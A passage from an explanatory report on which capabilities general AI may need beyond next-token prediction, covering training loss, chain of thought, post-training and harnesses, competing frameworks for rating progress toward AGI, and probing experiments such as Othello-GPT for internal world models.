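# Which capabilities general AI needs beyond next-token prediction

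## What next-token prediction is, and what "beyond" it can mean

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which get most of their knowledge from next-token prediction, the task of estimating which piece of text comes next, given the beginning. Models first trained this way can now translate, summarise and write software, and some people expect more of the same training to lead to general AI (AGI), an AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Others think something is missing but disagree about what it is. Their suggestions include a general-purpose internal picture of the world, the ability to follow instructions, planning, acting toward a goal over many steps, and self-improvement.

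Part of the disagreement arises because people use "next-token prediction" to mean a way of training, a way of producing text, and sometimes a theory of what these systems are.

### Tokens, loss and sampling

A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word. Most developers choose their tokens by byte-pair encoding, which finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the alphabet has grown from three symbols to five. On internet text, the same procedure turns roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand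 tokens.

Training text then becomes a long series of small questions. "The cat sat on the mat" yields the pairs "The" → "cat", "The cat" → "sat", and so on, as *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) explains. For each question the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a quantity called the loss measures how badly it did:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1})

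Here x_t is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the text is "The cat sat". The model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as an opening word, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "sat" 0.25 after "The cat". With natural logarithms the three terms are 2.30, 3.91 and 1.39, so the loss is 7.60. Tokens with lower probabilities add more to the loss, and a token with a probability of 1 adds nothing. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. If the probability of "sat" rises to 0.5, the loss drops to 6.91. Meta's Llama 3 models were trained this way on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues.

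To generate text, a program runs the model on the text so far and picks one token from the resulting probabilities. It can draw from the tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities or take the most likely one, the two options that *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues for separating two activities that are both called next-token prediction. During training, the model always predicts from the true preceding tokens, while in use it predicts from tokens it has generated itself. The well-known worry that small errors compound over a long answer applies only to use, and doesn't address whether training produced a good predictor.

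### Why the format excludes no behaviour

It is tempting to think that a system which emits one token at a time can't have the whole of an answer in view. The chain rule of probability shows why this doesn't follow. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

P(x_1, …, x_T) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_T | x_1…x_{T−1})

In the example, 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0005, and −log 0.0005 is 7.60, the same loss as before. Lowering the next-token loss on a text is the same as raising the probability of the whole text.

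Suppose a writer tosses a coin and then writes either "north north" or "south south". A next-token predictor can match this writer perfectly by giving each opening word a probability of one half and the matching second word a probability of 1. The writer decides before the first word, but the next-token probabilities still reproduce the effects of that decision. Bachmann and Nagarajan state the general fact that for every distribution over sequences, there is a next-token predictor that generates it. So if a flawless planner or mathematician produces text, some next-token predictor would produce statistically identical text. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) note the converse, that any next-token predictor defines a distribution over whole sequences.

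Such a predictor exists in principle, but it may be impossible to find or require too many resources to run. Any limit must therefore come from what training finds, what the data contain, or how much computation is available for each token.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a working memory forward. It proves that training such a network to minimise next-token loss yields a model whose output no checker of limited size, examining a limited stretch of tokens, can reliably distinguish from the training text. The theorem assumes the loss is minimised, but real training is a search that can end with a worse model. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple path-finding puzzle where this happens.

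Training text limits a model because the model can't learn regularities that leave no trace in it. But this doesn't necessarily limit the model to the ability of the people who wrote the text, since predicting a text can require more skill than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of an online list in which each entry shows the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy, but a predictor reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

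The same kind of example shows a limit on computation. Cao and Vempala use the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", and show that a model working token by token must fail at such prompts once the numbers are large enough, on the usual assumption that factoring large numbers is intractable. Models can also struggle with easier tasks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects problems whose steps depend on one another by training small transformers to combine a long string of operations into a single result. Models that wrote down the running result after every operation were right at every length tested, up to 128, but fell to chance when the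 researchers erased what the models had written.

Writing helps because each new token goes back in as input and gives the model another pass through its layers. This is the computational argument for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Erasing that reasoning lowered the accuracy of openly available models by 52 to 82 percentage points on the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no cap on the written steps can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. A system that can write for as long as it needs can get past the limit on what it computes for a single token.

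### Base model, post-training and harness

Prediction training produces what developers call a base model, and few members of the public have ever used one. Kelsey Piper (2026), in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, installed the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model carried on the sentence: "and the first president ever to resign under fire". It had treated the question as a fragment of some history book, and continued the book. (The answer is Rutherford B. Hayes.)

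Post-training covers all later changes developers make to the model's parameters. They train the model on example answers so that it responds to a request instead of adding to the request. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores complete responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

The last layer is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Piper describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to modify a video game. When Piper reported a crash and mentioned a screenshot on the desktop, the agent found the most recent screenshot, read the error message and repaired the code. The model still produced only tokens. The harness turned some of them into commands, ran them, and fed the results back as new text.

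People disagree about how much each layer contributes. Piper credits almost all the intelligent behaviour people see to the work done after the base model. A reader replied in the comments that almost all the information is in the base model, and that later training only shifts its predictions. Both could be right, because a base model may hold the facts needed to answer a question and still, like GPT-2, fail to answer it.

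### Three questions inside one phrase

With these layers in view, the claim that general AI must go "beyond next-token prediction" splits into separate questions.

Going "beyond" next-token prediction can mean using a different training objective. Bachmann and Nagarajan favour predicting several future tokens at once. Triggs (2026), in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, presents JEPA, a design that learns by predicting an internal encoding of missing input instead of the input itself. There is also a theoretical reason to change the objective. When no model of the chosen type fits the data exactly, a model trained on next-token prediction can have a larger error than the best available model, by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concludes that beating this barrier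 means abandoning next-token prediction. In a looser sense, developers have already gone beyond it, because every major chatbot has also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses instead of the prediction of existing text.

A model may also lack an ability for reasons unrelated to its training objective, as in the result from He and colleagues. Their theorems hold for every transformer, however it is trained. A developer who replaced the prediction loss with a different reward would still have a model with a fixed number of layers, so the loss is not the cause of this sort of failure.

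The remaining question is whether the system needs something outside the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if a model predicts each step well but makes occasional mistakes, a surrounding program could check its work and backtrack. Memory is another case, which Mohri and colleagues make precise by considering a player who uses a next-token model to forecast an opponent's moves in a repeated game such as rock-paper-scissors. The player aims to do about as well, against any opponent, as the best single fixed move would have done in hindsight. If the model's input includes the whole history of the game, a small adjustment achieves this with almost no loss of predictive accuracy, provided the player also randomises a little. If the input includes only a fixed window of recent moves, in some cases no such adjustment exists. A longer window restores the guarantee.

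The same failure can get a different answer to each question. In the prime factors example, a new objective would not make factoring easy, but written working would help with a number as small as 49990139543. A harness that lets the model call an ordinary program would find the factors quickly, since trial division needs at most about 224,000 steps. Whether that counts as the AI having the ability depends on whether "the AI" means the model or the whole system, and people often argue about limits without saying which.

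### Does the objective settle what the system is?

Many critics hold that a system trained to predict text is only a text predictor, so it is a mistake to say that it reasons or understands. Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that this view confuses levels.

Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, and it gave them learning algorithms. According to one influential theory, predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting the error. Yet a person adding a column of figures is carrying the one, not thinking about reproduction or forecasting sensations. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. The training objective likewise doesn't settle what goes on inside the trained model, which we can learn only by examining it.

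Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a case of next-token prediction. To do this, the model must track how many characters the line already contains. According to Alexander, it represents the count as a position on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. A single dimension would be too coarse, and using a separate one for each of a hundred positions would take too many. Training for prediction produced this mechanism, but nobody could have inferred it from the training objective.

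The comparison with the brain is the weaker part of Alexander's argument. A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that most theories of predictive coding don't offer it as the whole of human cognition. But the argument holds without the comparison, because evolution alone shows that a selection criterion can be very different from the mechanism it produces.

A more serious objection is that the training objective shapes how the model works. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because there is one right answer however odd it sounds. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence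 and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Reinforcement learning did not remove the effect in OpenAI's o1, an early model optimised for reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) found that o1 still did better on probable answers across four tasks, including decoding ciphers and reversing lists of words.

Another commenter on Alexander's blog argued that expecting a model to produce "text that might plausibly have occurred in its training corpus" predicts invented court cases and dead hyperlinks better than expecting true answers does. In the same discussion, a reader objected to the claim that language models do almost nothing but next-token prediction, because prediction is an objective, not a mechanism, and reinforcement learning alone could in principle have produced the same parameters. That is correct, but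 the cipher results still hold, since they concern models whose parameters were in fact shaped by prediction training.

Alexander can accept most of this, and the essay grants that each system's training history gives it particular strengths and weaknesses. The cipher results refute the stronger idea that the objective stops mattering once training ends, but they don't support the critics' conclusion either. A model that decodes 13% of improbable messages has the ability but uses it unreliably, since a guess at a whole string of words would almost never be right. The figures also come from models that are now at least two years old, so they are poor evidence of how large the effect is today. A model's origin as a text predictor is a good reason to test it on improbable answers, but it isn't enough to predict which abilities the tests will find.

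## Frameworks that divide progress toward general AI into stages

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in the same briefing, according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

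Several groups have tried to rate progress toward general AI on a scale instead of asking only whether a system has achieved it. They disagree about whether the scale should measure how well a system performs compared with people, what kind of work it does, how many human mental abilities it has, or how quickly it learns something new.

### Ladders of performance and of work

The earliest of the main scales comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, place a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Above a zero level for software without AI, there are five levels of performance:

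- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A system's generality is rated as either narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

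A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as Emerging AGI. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as Superhuman Narrow AI because it outperforms the world's top scientists at that one task.

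A tester can show that a system has not reached a level by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached a level requires a broad benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. Morris and colleagues did not propose such a benchmark or specify which tasks it should include or what share of them a system must pass, so placing a system at a level requires judgement.

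Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to classifying AI systems as either narrow or general, because a system that has mastered just over half of human tasks could get the same label as one that has mastered nearly all of them. They propose five degrees of generality, set out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The highest is a system that can do every cognitive task people do.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale because it depends on how people choose to use a system as well as what the system can do. At the lowest level that involves AI, a person controls the whole task and uses AI as a tool, such as a grammar checker. At higher levels, AI is a consultant that contributes when someone calls on it, a collaborator on equal terms, or an expert that leads the work under human guidance. The highest level is a fully autonomous agent. A company could build a very capable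 system and still use it only as a consultant.

OpenAI's ladder, which the company showed its staff in July 2024, sorts systems by the kind of work they do. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels that Bloomberg had first reported:

1. Chatbots, which converse
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which take actions
4. Innovators, which aid in invention
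5. Organizations, which do the work of an organization

*OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a Reasoner as a system that handles basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. An Agent can act for its user for "several days", according to Quartz. OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. The reports mention no test or pass mark for any level, so outsiders could not check this claim. Goldman also noticed that the levels don't indicate where AGI begins, which could be at Level 4, Level 5 or some level yet to come.

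### Profiles of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from patterns in a century of test results. The framework has ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

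| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
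| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities with their own points. Under on-the-spot reasoning, for example, planning is worth one point. One sample task is to plan a 14-day trip to three European cities, using only direct flights and reaching one city in time to meet a friend. Adaptation is worth another point and involves a card-sorting test in which the test-taker must work out an unstated rule from simple feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 earned the point for planning but not for adaptation.

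Some points are much harder to earn than others, so a total of 57% doesn't mean a system is 57% of the way to AGI in time or effort. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, ten came from vision and hearing, and none from storing memories. The scores date from October 2025, well before Astra.

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with a framework that gives no overall score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Executive functions include planning, setting goals and suppressing habitual responses.

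The protocol from Burnell and colleagues has three steps. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. A system that scores above the median in nine faculties but below it in the tenth has a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with at least some real-world work.

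So far this is a plan for measurement. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

They also chose to test the model together with its harness rather than the model alone, since developers often don't disclose the parts and people use them together anyway. This means the same model can look more intelligent in a better harness. And if a system can search the internet during a history test, the result measures searching instead of memory. They partly address this by giving the human participants the same tools.

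### Learning speed as the measure

All these frameworks rate a system by what it can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, thinks this overlooks what intelligence is. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argues that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks.

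Chollet's definition of intelligence compares systems by how efficiently they learn, without dividing progress into stages. If two programs both learn to win an unfamiliar game nine times out of ten, but one needs ten practice rounds and the other a million, a framework with stages based on performance would rank them equally because they have the same skill. Chollet's definition would rank the first far higher.

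The organisation ARC Prize runs tests designed on this principle. The best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). The newer ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

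Language models do especially poorly by this standard. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn much better than people do from much less reading. A model trained by next-token prediction on trillions of tokens fails that requirement, however well it performs after training.

### One system, two verdicts

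Suppose a company builds a chemistry system called Retort that matches GPT-5 on every text-only part of the Hendrycks tests but can't see or hear. It therefore loses the 4 points GPT-5 earned for vision, the 6 for hearing, and the 2 for visual and cross-modal working memory (holding sights, sounds and text in mind together). Its score is 57 − 4 − 6 − 2 = 45%.

The company runs Retort in a harness that lets it carry out simulations for a week at a time. Retort converses fluently, solves problems at a doctoral level without tools, works for days on its own, and has helped chemists invent a new catalyst. By OpenAI's definitions it is an Innovator, the fourth of five levels, but under the other framework it is less advanced than a chatbot from 2025.

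If the company gives Retort perfect sight and hearing, and working memory for what it sees and hears, its Hendrycks score rises by 28 points to 73%, and it is still an Innovator. If the company removes the harness instead, the score stays at 45%, but Retort can no longer act for days and so is no longer an Agent. It would also no longer be an Innovator if each level includes the ones below it, but the reported definitions do not specify whether they do.

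Aguilera Briones ran a similar comparison on a claim people make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on performance on chosen tasks, but not under DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks domains or Chollet's learning efficiency. The result under an economic definition was undetermined without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and someone else might judge the details differently, but the split is unsurprising because the definitions measure different things.

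The choice of definition also changes forecasts by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

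### Where the five capabilities fall

The frameworks also differ in which capabilities they score. The table shows where each framework places the five capabilities that people most often say next-token prediction lacks.

| Framework | Representation | Instruction following | Planning | Agency | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Not scored | Not scored; asking for clarification counts toward generality | Not named | Separate autonomy scale | Learning new skills, part of generality |
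| OpenAI's five levels (Axios) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; Level 2 problem-solving may need it | Level 3 | Not mentioned; AI research could fall under Level 4 |
| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Indirectly, through knowledge and reasoning | No score of its own | 1 point, under reasoning | No domain | Memory storage, 10 points; adaptation, 1 point |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Concept formation, under learning; world knowledge, under memory | No entry of its own | Executive functions | Goals under executive functions; actions and tools under generation | Learning; control of one's own thinking |
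| ARC-AGI (ARC Prize) | Not scored | Not scored | Part of ARC-AGI-3 | Tested through games | Efficiency of learning, the main measure |

None of these frameworks scores instruction following separately, although nearly every test depends on it. A system that continued the question instead of answering it, as the base version of GPT-2 did, would fail before anyone could measure its reasoning. The closest equivalent is an item in the Hendrycks memory tests that checks whether a system keeps applying a user's rules and preferences over time.

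Representation is hard to find in the table because both DeepMind frameworks are designed to rate systems only on what they accomplish, not on how they do it. A system with a detailed internal model of the world could therefore score the same as one that had memorised an enormous number of answers, unless the tasks were new to both. Chollet insists on novel tasks to try to tell the two apart.

One way to simplify the table is to sort the capabilities into two groups. Representation and self-improvement would cover what a system knows and how it gets better. Planning, instruction following and agency would cover how it turns knowledge into directed action. None of the five frameworks draws this line, but one writer comes close. shash42 (2025), in *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI*, separates three qualities:

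- generality, or being useful for as many tasks and fields as possible
- intelligence, or learning new skills from as few experiences as possible
- agency, or planning and performing a long chain of actions

shash42 separates these capabilities to help forecast progress, arguing that it jumps suddenly each time developers work out how to teach a model a new one. On this view, a forecaster should list the missing capabilities and consider each one instead of extending a single curve. In mid-2025, shash42 saw progress on tool use and longer tasks, and thought that learning from few experiences might take longer.

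That supports separating acting from learning, but not grouping representation with self-improvement, because shash42 treats broad knowledge as something AI already had in 2024 and efficient learning as still to come. The Hendrycks scores also count against that grouping. GPT-5 earned 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none of the 10 for storing new information, so one of the widest gaps in its profile falls inside the first group. On their website, Hendrycks and colleagues sort the domains under acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output, and none of these headings pairs knowledge with self-improvement.

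The second group is slightly more coherent. Burnell and colleagues put planning and goal setting in one faculty, separate from learning and memory, because both serve goal-directed behaviour. But they place tool use and computer control under generation because carrying out an action well is partly separate from choosing it. For example, a system might correctly decide to press a button but click in the wrong place.

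Self-improvement also overlaps with other stages. One form of it, AI that does AI research, requires planning and long stretches of independent work. Similarly, shash42 discusses memory under long action horizons, because a system that works on something for months has to remember what it has done.

People who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that language models, by contrast, have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. If he is right, the two groups are a way of sorting tests and training methods, and are unlikely to match separate parts inside a model.

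### Does one stage require the last?

In DeepMind's framework, each performance level includes the one below, because a system at the 90th percentile has also passed the 50th. This order follows only from how percentiles work, so it doesn't imply that reasoning comes before planning, or that a developer can't go from an Emerging system to an Expert one in a single release. Morris and colleagues think progress may be uneven, and that a system able to learn new skills may advance faster. They also worry about the order in which abilities arrive, since strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that doesn't yet have strong ethical reasoning.

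*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter ladder. It sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes a system's worst result in each:

F_f(π) = the lowest score of system π on any set of tests in family f

The level labelled "AGI" requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement. To reach any level, a system must meet that level's threshold in every family, so strong reasoning can't make up for failing the memory tests. In the Hendrycks framework, by contrast, a system can score zero in one whole domain and still total 90%.

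That puts self-improvement at the threshold of AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), instead lists recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, as one of four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence. It adds that a mild form, in which AI creates or selects better training data for its successors, is plausibly happening already. Self-improvement could thus come before, at or after the arrival of AGI, depending on how much of it one requires.

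OpenAI's levels are different kinds of activity, so their order is a prediction about which ones AI will achieve first. There is some reason to expect this order, since an agent that works for days must solve problems along the way. But the reported definitions don't require AI to reach one level before the next, and Goldman thought in 2024 that OpenAI might skip a level or two.

The company's products have come in roughly the predicted order: chatbots, then o1 and other reasoning models, then agents. The top three levels, however, have arrived more or less together. Work that fits the later levels followed in 2026, when AI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues list both. The translation fits Level 3 because it took days of action, but it also resembles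 the work of a whole team, which is closer to Level 5.

AlphaFold is a clearer exception to the order of OpenAI's stages. It was aiding scientific discovery before ChatGPT existed, and it can't hold a conversation. A defender could fairly reply that the stages are for general systems and AlphaFold is a narrow one, but that would mean the order describes one company's route with language models more than a law about AI.

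The most easily tested prediction comes from DeepMind's autonomy scale. Morris and colleagues thought that fully autonomous agents would probably arrive with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, which perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. But developers were already selling programming agents such as Claude Code in 2025, before AI had reached that level. At the time, GPT-5 could not store long-term memories or pass the card-sorting test.

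Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Morris and colleagues assume that such an agent behaves as intended without continuous oversight and consults a person when needed. An agent whose work a programmer has to check may count only as a collaborator or an expert on their scale. Agents that act over many steps therefore came earlier than the scale suggests, but the prediction is still open for agents that need no continuous oversight.

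*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes furthest in arguing against ladders of stages. It sorts the requirements for general intelligence into eight clusters and argues that none reduces to another, so meeting one is not in itself progress on the rest. A developer who announces a breakthrough in reasoning, for example, should have to show how the system does on all eight. The argument is philosophical and doesn't rule out one training method improving many abilities at once. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 in seven of the ten Hendrycks domains.

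Stages are still useful if they are defined more loosely. *Four Phases of AGI* divides progress into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent systems, and treats the phases as unequal in width, with blurry boundaries. A system can be in one phase overall while some of its abilities belong to another. Stages used this way are a shorthand for discussing risks and policy, and they don't predict which capability comes next.

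### Arbitrary lines and interested authors

Each of these scales has boundaries that somebody chose. Nothing special happens at the 90th percentile, for example. The Hendrycks framework gives planning one point, the same as musical judgement, which covers questions such as which of two notes is higher. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, calls even the human level "an arbitrary point".

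Morris and colleagues answer that an imperfect measurement still forces people to define their goals, and they cite the levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators a common vocabulary for self-driving cars. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally to favour breadth. They also publish the score for every part, so a reader who thinks planning deserves more than one point can recalculate the total. OpenAI's levels have no scores to recalculate. Axios suggested that the company might just be replacing one vague term with others, since "reasoning" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

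A more pointed criticism is that the scales serve the companies that write them. Goldman noted that a position just below Level 2 made OpenAI appear to be neither lagging behind nor leaping ahead. Money was also at stake, because under OpenAI's structure at the time, its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before that point. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI planned to share the levels with investors, and Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders could revise them after feedback from employees, investors and the board.

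By September 2026 the contractual reason had ended. Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in the agreement with Microsoft, and he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler says AGI has become a marketing term.

Aguilera Briones replies that a definition isn't false just because its author has a stake in the result, and that critics can't infer a person's motive from the fact that they benefit. The better questions are who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it. Based on the available reports, OpenAI's scale does badly on these questions, because the company wrote the levels, placed itself on them and could change them.

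The charge of self-interest is weaker against Google DeepMind. Its 2023 framework placed the company's own Bard and Gemini at the lowest level of general AI, alongside ChatGPT. Under its 2026 framework, an independent third party would audit both the tasks and the results. The Hendrycks paper lists no authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and one of its authors is Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. This independence addresses the suspicion of self-interest, but it doesn't justify making planning worth one point.

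## General-purpose representation: what prediction training supplies

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in every layer. These numbers, called activations, form the model's representation of the text, which it can reuse for many tasks. The same representation of a paragraph about Paris might help the model translate it, summarize it or answer a quiz question about it. Some researchers think prediction training produces a world model, an internal representation of how a situation changes, including in response to actions. Others think it mostly produces shortcuts that predict text well but fail on unfamiliar input.

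### Why better prediction takes knowledge

A good next-word predictor has to keep track of a sentence's subject, because "are" is more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though "cabinet" is singular. It needs a fact to complete "The capital of Australia is". To complete "Mia put the ring in the drawer, then moved it to the safe. The ring is in the", it has to track where the ring is now.

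Suppose half the stories in the training text move the ring from the drawer to the safe, and half move it the other way. If a model has the same activations after both kinds of story, it must give the same probabilities for the last word. The best it can do is 0.5 for "drawer" and 0.5 for "safe", which adds 0.69 to the loss each time. A model that distinguishes the two cases can give the right word a probability near 1 and add almost nothing to the loss. Training therefore favours parameters that track the ring. The same reasoning applies to any two texts that tend to have different continuations.

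But next-token training rewards encoding a difference only if it affects a prediction. If nothing in the text ever depends on the colour of the ring, the loss doesn't train the model to encode it. The model may not need a full summary of the situation either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) formally defines a belief state as a summary of the text so far that predicts everything that might follow as well as the text itself does. A recurrent network can't reread its input, so to predict every next token as well as possible, it must keep everything relevant to the whole future in memory, according to *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it can leave some of the computation until later. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that neither next-token training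 nor training to predict several tokens at once guarantees a belief state at the point where the model computes its output.

Benjamin Spiegel's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) makes a related objection. If a model can predict the next token using something easier to learn than a world model, training will probably produce that instead. Researchers can't tell from theory alone which of the two a given model has learned, so they have to look inside it or test it on something new.

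### Looking for a board inside a network

The classic experiment used the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares that players chose, not the board or the rules.

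Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that start on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network encoded the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations while the model is left unchanged. Here, each probe took the activations after a given move and predicted whether a particular square was empty, black or white. If a probe succeeds on new games, the activations must contain information about the board. Because a powerful probe might work out some of the answer by itself, they also trained probes on a network with random parameters. In the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares in the trained network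 and 26.2% in the random one.

Those probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, never got below 20% error. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the labels were the problem. The first linear probes classified discs as black or white, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Linear probes trained on those labels work well.

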